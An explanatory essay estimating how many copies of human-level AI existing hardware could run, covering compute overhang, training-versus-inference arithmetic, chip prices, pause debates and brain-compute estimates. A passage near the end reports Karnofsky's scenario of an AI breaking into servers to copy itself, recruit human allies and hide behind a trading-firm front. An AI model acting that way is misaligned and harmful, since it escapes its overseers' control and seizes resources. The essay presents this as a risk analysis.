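# Running many copies of human-level AI: compute overhang, speed, and the price of hardware

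## The question and the quantities it turns on

Raising and training a human worker takes about two decades, while loading a computer program onto a free machine and starting it takes minutes. If a program could do a person's job, the number of copies that could work at once would depend on how many machines exist and how much of a machine each copy uses.

That number matters because it determines how much changes when such a program first appears. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the likely size of the first population of human-level AI systems, describes a range of outcomes. If each system is very expensive to run, only a few can exist, and the world carries on almost as before. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to matching the 135 million people who worked full time in the United States in 2024. *How many digital workers could OpenAI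 deploy*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that a shortage of labour limits how fast an economy can grow, and that nobody can double the human population in a year, whereas a company can double its stock of chips.

Only the software can be copied quickly, though. Denain and Rivière, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, contrast programs, which spread almost instantly, with robots, which factories have to build one by one from physical components. Once spare chips run out, adding digital workers also depends on manufacturing, because more chips have to be made to run them.

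### Human-level systems and digital minds

A human-level system can do a person's cognitive work to the standard an employer would accept from a person. *Counting AGIs* uses a demanding definition, under which the system can independently do virtually anything a human professional can. A digital mind is any AI system or brain emulation that can do a person's cognitive work, whether or not it is conscious. A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, working on its own stream of tasks.

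Today's models match people on some tasks and fall short on others. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, could do certain debugging jobs for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. But people could also do many tasks that no AI system could, however much computing it had. That gap remains. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. So any count of digital workers made today holds only for the tasks that models can do, and a count of seven million would not mean that AI could fill seven million jobs.

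### The units

Training builds a model once, by adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine how it responds. GPT-4's training took about 95 days. Inference is running the finished model, which is how copies do their work. Epoch AI estimated that inference used about 44% of OpenAI's computing in 2025, with training and experiments using the rest.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The arithmetic it performs to produce a token is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one multiplication or one addition. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two FLOP per token for every parameter it uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion FLOP per token. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second.

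Chips differ a good deal in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, has a peak speed of about 2,000 trillion operations per second at the low precision that AI work now uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts other chips by dividing their peak speed by the H100's. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

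Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's specified peak speed that a real workload achieves. It is low for inference, where Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30%, partly because of memory. To write each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the text so far, and its arithmetic units are often idle while the data arrive. H100-equivalents count only arithmetic capacity, so they don't reflect differences in utilisation, which can be large. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An estimate based on H100-equivalents and fixed utilisation would have missed more than half of that growth.

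### How many copies

*Counting AGIs* gets its population from a single division: the computing available, over the computing that one system needs. It helps to split the first of these into three parts, because they vary for different reasons:

**number of copies = installed hardware × share redirected × utilisation ÷ computing needed per copy**

Installed hardware is the combined peak speed of the chips already in place. The share redirected is the fraction of that speed that people use to run digital minds rather than to train new models, run experiments or serve other customers.

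That share is the least technical term and may be the hardest to estimate. Most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Developers also don't always use the chips they own or own the chips they use. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of what they run on, while Google rents out or uses elsewhere a large portion of its own chips, making that portion unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Counting AGIs* doubts that the first company with a human-level system could simply rent everybody else's machines, because rival firms would be bidding for the same chips and a government that ran the project would probably keep it on its own secure machines. The essay therefore counts roughly the hardware that the developer used for training. Somebody who expects an open market in computing would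 use a much higher share.

An example shows how the terms fit together. All the numbers in it are invented.

- A country has 1 million AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which makes 10²¹ FLOP/s in total.
- Their owners turn over 20% of the chips to digital minds, and the chips reach 10% of peak speed. That leaves 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of useful arithmetic.
- Each copy writes 50 tokens a second at 200 billion FLOP per token, so it needs 10¹³ FLOP/s.

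Dividing 2 × 10¹⁹ by 10¹³ gives 2 million copies. If programmers halve the computing that each copy needs, the country can run 4 million copies without buying more chips.

The equation is true by definition, so all the uncertainty is in its inputs, and errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four terms is wrong by a factor of three, and all four errors push the answer the same way, the answer is off by a factor of 81. Real estimates are about this uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the number of digital workers OpenAI could have deployed in 2025 ran from 400,000 to around 300 million.

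### Copies, speed and total work

The invented country could also run 1 million copies at 100 tokens a second instead of 2 million at 50. The total number of tokens is the same on paper, but the two workforces suit different tasks. In plenty of work, each step depends on the one before, so extra copies can't speed it up in proportion to their number, just as a thousand readers can't finish one novel a thousand times sooner than a single reader. The pace of such work depends on serial speed, meaning how fast one copy thinks compared with a person. For separate tasks, such as answering a million unrelated letters, more copies help as much as faster ones.

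On real chips, doubling the speed of each stream more than halves the number of streams a chip can run. In *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis reports the cost of running a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nvidia's B200 chip produces a million tokens for $0.06 when each user receives 75 tokens a second, and for $0.16 when each receives 145. At the higher speed, each stream runs almost twice as fast, but the chip produces well under half as many tokens an hour, so it can run only roughly a fifth as many streams.

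The third quantity is total work. Expressing it as a number of people requires an estimate of how many tokens equal a day's labour, which Epoch AI made in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR has timed with human programmers. On those tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a working day.

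The choice of yardstick changes the estimate at least threefold. Each copy in the invented country, running day and night at 50 tokens a second, writes 4.3 million tokens a day. The 2 million copies do the work of 36 million people by the first yardstick and between 1 million and 11 million by the second. The second seems the better guide where someone has timed the tasks, because it compares finished work with finished work, but it is based on software problems and may not carry over to other jobs.

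Published estimates often switch between these quantities with little warning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written of "millions of instances" of a future model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs* multiplies the two to get hundreds of millions of human-equivalents, which measures total work rather than the number of copies. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, convert running agents into full-time employees. The full study behind their article, Epoch AI's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (2026), estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once. Li and Bye convert these into 140 to 700 million employees only by counting hours, since an agent can run for 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40. They don't account for how fast or how well the agents work.

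AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, is unusually clear because it gives the number of copies and their speed separately. It has a leading company running about 1 million copies at the end of 2027, each at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of the company's compute. The speed multiple depends on how fast a human is assumed to think. The forecast equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which puts human thinking at 10 words a second. Epoch AI uses a little over 6, so by its measure the same copies would run at nearly 80 times human speed.

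### Three prices

"The price of hardware" can mean a chip's manufacturing cost, its purchase price, or its hourly rental price. These can change independently.

Nvidia's B200 chip costs about $6,400 to make, nearly half of that for memory, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Buyers reportedly pay $30,000 to $40,000. Not all of the difference is profit, since Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the research that went into the design, among other things. The purchase price covers only the chip, which also needs a server, a network and a building with power. AIMultiple's *GPU index* gives a median rental list price of $7.99 an hour in November 2026. At that rate, renting one B200 continuously for six months costs $35,000, the middle of the purchase range.

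List prices overstate what people pay. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a preliminary median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, compared with $2.74 for transactions. But even with a large discount, renting a B200 would cost far more than the $1.73 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates it costs the largest cloud companies to own one.

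Rents can also rise without any change in the chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Many of those chips had been in use for years, so their production costs were already fixed.

A more expensive chip can provide computing more cheaply. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's leading AI chip sold for $5,700 in 2016 and its 2022 successor, the H100, sold for $34,000, but the H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A claim that digital minds will make hardware more expensive is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to the price of a chip or the price of a given amount of computing.

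The question has two parts. The first is how many copies could run when human-level software first arrives, using only the machines that people have already built. If those machines are plentiful, as in the situation AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes, many copies of the first human-level system could be running almost immediately. The second is what the next machine will cost once digital minds are at work on every machine that can run them. If a copy earns more than its machine costs, every owner has a reason to want another machine. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

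## Hardware overhang: why spare machines might be waiting

AI Impacts uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation where someone develops the software for a powerful AI when there is already enough hardware to run many such systems. The owners switch their hardware over to it, and many copies are soon running. If the hardware needed to run the software is still expensive when the software is developed, powerful AI stays rare until hardware gets cheaper.

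There can be a large hardware overhang even when no chips are idle, because AI Impacts' definition covers any hardware that its owners could divert. Few AI chips sit unused now. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), AI agents have created enough demand to fill every available chip, old or new. But owners would have a reason to switch their chips to running digital minds if that earned more than the chips' present work.

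Not everybody uses the term this way. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, an essay from 2023, reports that the writer's friends defined it differently, most commonly as meaning that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The writer thought this definition useless, since very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. The writer preferred to use the term for situations where developers could quickly make their largest training runs much bigger. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, used the term to mean that people could already build a far more powerful AI but haven't noticed. As evidence, it compared the roughly $5 million of computing used to train GPT-3 with the roughly $40 billion a year that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending on research and equipment.

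Those last two meanings are about how big a model somebody could train, while AI Impacts' definition is about how many copies somebody could run. A commenter at AI Impacts says people now use the word less often to mean that models are cheap to run, but gives a good reason to keep that sense in mind. A single training run could produce a capability that nobody had before, and anybody with the model's parameters could then run many copies of it.

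### Scarce machines or scarce ideas

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, worked out when to expect an overhang. They began with an argument that Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and other forecasters had made in various forms:

1. Hardware keeps improving exponentially, so within several decades processing power beyond that of the human brain becomes cheap.
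2. Once it is cheap, programmers probably develop human-level software within another two decades.
3. So human-level AI probably arrives before 2060.

Sandberg summarised their conference talk in a 2010 blog post, *Why early singularities are softer*. The post's version of the argument has slightly different dates and adds the premise that human-level AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.

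He found it plausible that hardware would keep improving. Critics usually attack the claim that cheap hardware brings good software, because people can have a fast machine without knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware had made AI perform better. They found some in fields including chess, computer vision and text processing, but in many fields the link was weak, and better software had often produced the larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

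One explanation for a hardware overhang is that progress in AI depends on rare ideas, and adding people doesn't produce them proportionally faster. Ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand can do in ten, because experiments take time and each step depends on the result of the last.

What happens after the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software was scarce. Suppose hardware was scarce and programmers already knew how to write the software. They would build human-level AI as soon as they could afford a machine just big enough to run it. The first AI would then take up something like the largest supercomputer of its day, leaving little hardware for copies. More copies would have to wait for more hardware, so an intelligence explosion could at first go no faster than hardware grows.

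Now suppose that ideas were scarce. Hardware keeps getting cheaper after it could have run a human-level mind, but nobody knows how to build one. If the price of computing halves every two years and the ideas come twenty years after the hardware, a budget that would once have paid for one copy will pay for about a thousand. The hardware's owners could also use the surplus to make each copy faster or larger.

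So people who think the software is easy should expect human-level AI to arrive early and change to be gradual afterwards, while those who think it is hard should expect a late arrival and sudden change. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late arrival with smooth change. He considered sudden change dangerous because most societies would be unprepared and the leading developers would be tempted to compromise on safety. Slowing hardware progress might help, but he doubted that anybody would want to.

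Since 2022, progress in AI has mostly driven the growth of hardware, whereas the overhang argument assumes that hardware improves on its own schedule. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chip makers were already producing close to 100 million graphics processors (GPUs) a year, mostly for video games. Most AI models run on GPUs, and the chip makers could switch their factories to AI designs. Second Thoughts puts the growth in AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at a thousandfold, although the same essay's seven-month doubling time implies less than 200-fold growth by May 2026. On either figure, most of today's AI hardware exists because AI software started to work. Much of the spare capacity in 2022 was in the factories, and turning it into running machines has taken years.

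### What training leaves behind

Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case also assumes that running the first AI uses up its builders' budget. That might be true of a mind programmed by hand. But today's developers have to train their models first, and training takes vastly more computation than running one copy. A developer who can only just afford to train a human-level model therefore has enough machines to run a great many copies when training ends, even though hardware was the limit.

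A short derivation gives the number. Call the number of parameters N and the number of tokens in the training data D. To learn from one token, the model first predicts it, which takes about 2N operations, the same as writing a token. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4N more. The whole run takes 6ND operations, and if it lasts T seconds, the machines perform 6ND ÷ T operations a second. The finished model needs only 2N operations to write a token, so the same machines at the same rate can write

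**(6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T tokens per second**

The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model takes more compute to run, but the cluster that trained it on the same data in the same time had to be bigger by the same factor. A cluster that trains a model on D tokens in T seconds processes D ÷ T tokens a second. Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so after training the same cluster can generate 3D ÷ T tokens a second.

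For a training run on 10¹³ tokens that lasts 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, the formula gives 3 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run 300,000 copies. The number is large because the training run processes so much data in so little time. A single copy reading the same data at 10 tokens a second would need about 32,000 years.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the same figure for GPT-4 in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He assumed that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. To estimate the model's size, he used a rule of thumb that training uses computation most efficiently with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. That gave 500 billion parameters and therefore 10¹² operations per token.

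Davidson guessed GPT-4's size, and the guess affects the result more than the formula might suggest. Because he started from the total number of operations, a smaller model would have been trained on more data. If GPT-4 used a third as many parameters per token as he assumed, its cluster could have run 900,000 copies.

Davidson expected the number of copies to grow. He assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters of GPT-4 and ten times the data, and that GPT-6 would grow by the same factors again, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. By the formula, all of that growth comes from the data, because the extra parameters increase the compute needed to run each copy and the size of the training cluster by the same factor.

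*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post from April 2024, started from chips instead. Meta had trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs. The post estimated that one H100 could generate about 2,000 tokens a second with that model, enough for 50 copies at 40 tokens a second each, so the cluster could run 1.2 million copies. That speed is believable, because at 140 billion operations per token it uses 14% of the chip's peak, within the range that Epoch AI assumes for inference. But neither Llama 3 nor GPT-4 could do a person's whole job, so both estimates count copies, not human-equivalent workers.

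Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, gives a far larger number. He took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's report, which estimates how much computing AI needs by comparison with the brain, and he assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. Training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The same amount of computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky expressed this as "several hundred million copies for about a year each", which he compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the copies could then earn enough to buy or rent hardware for billions more.

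Davidson's figures for GPT-4, divided in the same way, give about 95,000 years of one copy's work. Karnofsky's total is over three thousand times larger because he assumed a training run some 33,000 times the size of GPT-4's, but only ten times as much compute to run each copy. Both of his inputs were forecasts. He assumed that running a copy would take a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, which raised the count, and that training would also take less than her central estimate, which lowered it. He noted that using her central figures for both would have given a higher count. The essay is best read as a record of how large a gap forecasters thought possible between training compute and running compute before anybody had built human-level AI.

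### How much of the ratio survives

Chips work less efficiently when they run a model than when they train it, but the derivation assumes equal efficiency. In training, the whole text already exists, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes the calculations within each training step as massively parallel. A copy writing new text has to finish one token before it can start the next, which leaves the chips waiting on memory. If a cluster reaches 40% of its peak speed in training and 10% in running copies, it can run 75,000 copies instead of 300,000.

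Running many copies on the same chips recovers some of the loss, because the chips can fetch the model's parameters once and use them for every copy. But each copy also needs its own memory for data about what it has read and written. In the discussion of *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one commenter argued that this memory, rather than arithmetic, would limit the number of copies. An H100 can do up to about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory, so keeping its arithmetic units busy requires roughly 1,000 copies to share each fetch. If each copy has a terabyte of its own data, those copies need 1,000 terabytes of memory. The commenter supposed that human-level AI might need a model of around 100 trillion parameters, and that each copy's own data might need 1% as much memory as the model. A million copies would then need about 10 million GPUs.

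Another commenter thought the loss was smaller, perhaps a factor of three to ten, and cited prices. OpenAI was charging three times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and Anthropic five times as much. The first commenter replied that those prices are averages over all customers, many of whom ask short questions that need hardly any memory. That seems right, and it matters for digital minds because a copy that has worked on a project for a week has to keep far more in memory than one that has just answered a question about history. The prices may therefore understate how much efficiency a cluster would lose by running a workforce of such copies.

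Long reasoning also makes the ratio less favourable, because a copy may have to write out much more than a person would think through to do the same work. A cluster that writes 3 million tokens a second writes about 260 billion a day. GPT-5 uses 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day of programming, so the cluster would do the work of between 32,000 and 325,000 people. If a model needed 80 million tokens for the same work, the cluster would do the work of about 3,000 people.

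A developer can often get better answers from an existing model by letting it think for longer, without training a bigger one. The first system to do a person's job might be a model that needs an enormous amount of reasoning to do it well enough. Human-level AI would then arrive sooner but with fewer copies. That would be closer to AI Impacts' opposite case, where the first powerful AI is expensive and rare. How long it stayed rare would depend on how quickly programmers made it cheaper to run.

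The derivation is different for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Each token takes about 2N operations to write and 6N to learn from, or 8N in all. If the model writes D tokens during training, the cluster could afterwards write up to 4D ÷ T tokens a second. The actual speed may be lower, because writing uses the hardware less efficiently than learning does. If writing takes up nearly all of the training time, the cluster is already writing about as fast as it can, and its speed afterwards is not much more than D ÷ T.

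This makes the count smaller for a given D, but also more certain. A developer who uses reinforcement learning on a large scale has been running huge numbers of copies for months, which weakens the objection to Davidson's calculation that a cluster built for training may be badly suited to running copies. The developer also has a strong reason to use machines that run copies well, since, as Nesov observes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, slow text generation leaves time for fewer training steps in a few months.

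All of these calculations assume that the copies use the whole cluster, but developers usually want to start training the next model when they finish the last. If copies get a 6% share, as in AI 2027's scenario, a cluster with room for 300,000 runs 18,000. Computing is also scarce at the companies most likely to build such a system. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that people at several leading laboratories worried that they hadn't spent enough on it. On the other hand, the formula leaves out machines that weren't used for training. OpenAI, for example, could run digital minds on some of its many inference machines without touching its training cluster.

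Several of these corrections can apply at once. Suppose the cluster in the example runs copies at a quarter of its training efficiency, its owner gives them half of the machines, and the copies need as many tokens as GPT-5 did. The cluster would do the work of 4,000 to 40,000 people. That is far below 300,000, but it is still the workforce of a large company, for an owner who could only just afford to train one model. Shulman and Sandberg expected a hardware-limited developer to have little to spare for copies. With trained models, that happens only if each one needs an extraordinary amount of reasoning.

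### Would a pause build up an overhang?

Slowing AI down could backfire if it means that more machines are waiting when human-level AI arrives. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) illustrates the worry with an imaginary ban that stops all progress in AI capabilities, everywhere, for five years. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train much larger models than before, and capabilities rise rapidly towards where they would have been. Safety researchers then have less time to study each new level of capability than they would have with steady progress, and everyone else has less time to adapt. The overhang here is mainly unused capacity for training, though the better chips would also run more copies.

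Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave this argument in 2023 as a reason to move fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise it in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They regard it as an excuse, since Altman went on to build far more computing hardware. That is awkward for him, but it doesn't refute the argument. Chips that developers use fully as soon as they arrive don't build up into an unused stock for training, but they do increase the number of copies that could run once human-level software exists.

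According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training leads to a later surge only if somebody lifts or evades it suddenly and progress can then largely catch up. A government could avoid the surge by raising the permitted size of training runs a little each year, no matter how many chips were unused.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay published in 2024, distinguishes the claim that a pause does more harm than good from the claim that it helps less than people expect. If the surge after a pause only partly makes up for lost progress, the pause still gives people some extra time. Such a surge supports the claim that the pause helps less than expected, but showing that it does more harm than good would take further argument.

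How big the surge could be depends partly on how fast chips improve. The computation per dollar of Nvidia's chips rose seventeenfold from 2016 to 2022, or about fourfold every three years. A commenter on the same essay imagined much faster progress, with Nvidia releasing three generations of graphics card during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the one before, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing.

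Even fourfold may be too much, because chip makers would lose customers during a pause. AI Impacts notes in the same 2023 survey that AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. This argument has since become stronger. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's production of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026, and 69% of it in 2027. If companies couldn't train better models, some would have much less reason to pay for new factories. But they might still want chips to run their existing models, so a ban on training alone would reduce demand less than a ban on AI.

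#### Overhangs in other technologies

The survey examined whether such surges happen, using several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of technologies that might have advanced in sudden jumps. A true precedent would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because something had kept improving during the pause. The survey found no good example of this pattern.

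The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses. Engineers kept improving engines during the war and developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before stalling again, never quite reaching the earlier trend. Hardly anybody was spending much money on the record, and with more at stake somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

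Other cases looked similar but had different causes. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then jumped back to its trend, but it stalled because the next design needed three improvements at once. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general became more efficient, yet people drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. The discussion under *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* considers warships between the world wars. The US Navy's growth may have roughly fit the overhang pattern, but no other great power's did, and the size of a navy depends more on international tensions than on technology.

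Apart from weaker demand for chips, AI Impacts suggests political and financial reasons. Governments find it easier to pass restrictions than to repeal them, and rarely repeal them completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and students, and although the money might return quickly, the people would take longer.

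One reader of AI Impacts objected that AI could differ from these technologies. Most of them depended on research into the technology itself, which a ban would stop, while AI may depend mainly on computing, which would keep getting cheaper. Land speed records support this objection, since the one partial surge came in a field that relied on jet engines developed for other uses. But car racers bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so engine makers had no reason to slow down when racing stopped. AI accounts for a large share of chip sales, so chip makers would have a reason to slow down if AI stopped. The survey makes a full surge after a pause look unlikely, and AI's share of the chip market makes it look even less likely. Neither point affects the copies that a training cluster could run, which would be possible with or without a pause.

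#### Whether steady progress is safer

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree more fundamentally with the case for speed. Its supporters hoped that if the best AI always needed a large part of the world's computing, no single breakthrough could release thousands of powerful copies at once. If Anyone Builds It gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that intelligence may have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level minds was gradual for those living through it, but fast by the standards of evolution, and too fast for other animals to adapt. Another is that an AI that filled much of the world's hardware might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand faster AIs.

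They argue that there is much room for improvement by comparing a modern data centre, which uses as much electricity as a small city, with a human being, who uses about as much as a large light bulb. But the data centre serves a great many copies, and the comparison is with one person. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at the Llama 3 estimate of 50 copies per chip, each copy uses about 14 watts, against roughly 100 for a person. A data centre's total electricity use is therefore poor evidence of how much further AI could improve, although these figures don't show that AI is more efficient than the brain, because Llama 3 couldn't do a person's work.

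Their other reason needs no assumptions about thresholds. If building an AI takes more computing than running one, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware for fast copies. This is the reasoning in the derivation above, and it weakens the case for hurrying to prevent an overhang. A developer that uses every chip it has, and never lets a backlog form, could still run thousands of copies when training ends. Hurrying could reduce that number, because the cluster would be smaller, but not to one.

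Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a gradual series of smarter AIs would do much for safety. They argue that nobody knows how to make an AI care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how. People who favour steady progress would answer that researchers learn more from existing systems than from imagined ones. Estimates of spare hardware can't settle this dispute, because it is about how safety research advances.

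Restraint in using AI could also leave spare machines. Karnofsky considers a world in which people have human-level AI but deliberately run it on only a tiny part of their hardware. Carl Shulman, quoted in Cold Takes, calls this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The number of copies would be small only because the owners of the machines chose to keep it small. Anyone who had the model and could buy or rent enough computing could start a large population of copies, which could then earn the money to rent more. Karnofsky particularly feared that a single AI might break into enough servers to copy itself, find human allies and grow from there, while looking from outside like a trading firm with a large computing bill.

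## How much computing one human-level copy needs

When we calculate how many copies of a model can run on the cluster that just trained it, the model's size cancels out. On other hardware, the number depends on how many operations per second one copy uses while doing a person's work. Nobody can measure that directly, because no system yet does everything a person can. Estimates based on the human brain, the speed of human thought, and the tasks that models already finish differ by a factor of more than ten billion.

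### The brain as a yardstick

Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, used the brain as a reference point because it is the only system that certainly does human-level work. She found published estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from about 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸, and called them very inaccurate. She estimated that the world's computers could then perform at least 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, enough to run 200 minds at the median estimate and nearly 7 million at the lowest.

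Much of this spread comes from people asking different questions. Grace (2015) traced the lowest figure to Hans Moravec, who put the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would be enough to reproduce what the brain does. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked in 2008 what it would take to simulate the brain itself, and their answer depended on how much biology the simulation included. Simulating neurons that only send each other electrical spikes takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour inside each cell raises this to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10²⁵. At 2015 prices, an hour of computing cost about $3 for Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion for the most detailed simulation. Copying a particular person might require that much detail, but building a machine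 that drafts contracts probably wouldn't.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) based its estimate on communication instead. It used a benchmark of how fast computers pass messages through a large network, and put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Converting communication speed to FLOP/s this way works only if brains and computers have a similar balance between communication and arithmetic.

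Most of the later arguments start from synapses, the connections between neurons. In the report that Karnofsky drew on, Ajeya Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by one spike a second and one operation per spike, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or half the peak speed of an H100. In a separate report, Joseph Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations per spike, so his version of the method gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also tried three other methods. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) summarises his overall range as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which excludes his synapse-based estimates below 10¹⁵.

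#### The case for a very low requirement

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too high. He counts 10¹⁴ synapses, each passing on at most one spike a second, and allows one operation per spike because he thinks much of what a synapse does is simple logic. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and he argues that the real requirement is lower, perhaps by a factor of 100.

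His reason is that imitating a machine takes far more work than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator while the calculator multiplies them. Both give the right answer, but the simulation is orders of magnitude slower. Byrnes later added the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, although rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

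Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a PC with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. By early 2023 Nvidia had apparently sold about 130,000 of the cards, mostly to individuals.

He admits he has no derivation for the factor of 100. He is also describing mature software, about three years after the method of building such an AI becomes widely known, so the first human-level system could need much more computing. He thinks the most likely mistake is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use brute force instead.

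A brain-like design would also mean that the hardware used for training could run far fewer copies. Byrnes notes that becoming a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of engineering. If an AI learned that efficiently, a cluster that trained it in a year could then run only about 20 copies, compared with Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million. The overhang would instead come from the world's other computers, a great many of which could run a copy.

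#### The case for a very high requirement

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders begin with the same synapse counts and multiply them by 100,000. A factor of 1,000 accounts for the complexity of neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the signals of a single pyramidal cell, the most common kind of neuron in the cortex (the brain's outer layer). The other factor of 100 accounts for the processing neurons do between spikes. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second and processes its inputs even when it doesn't fire, so counting one event a second misses most of the processing. Together the two factors raise the estimate from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s.

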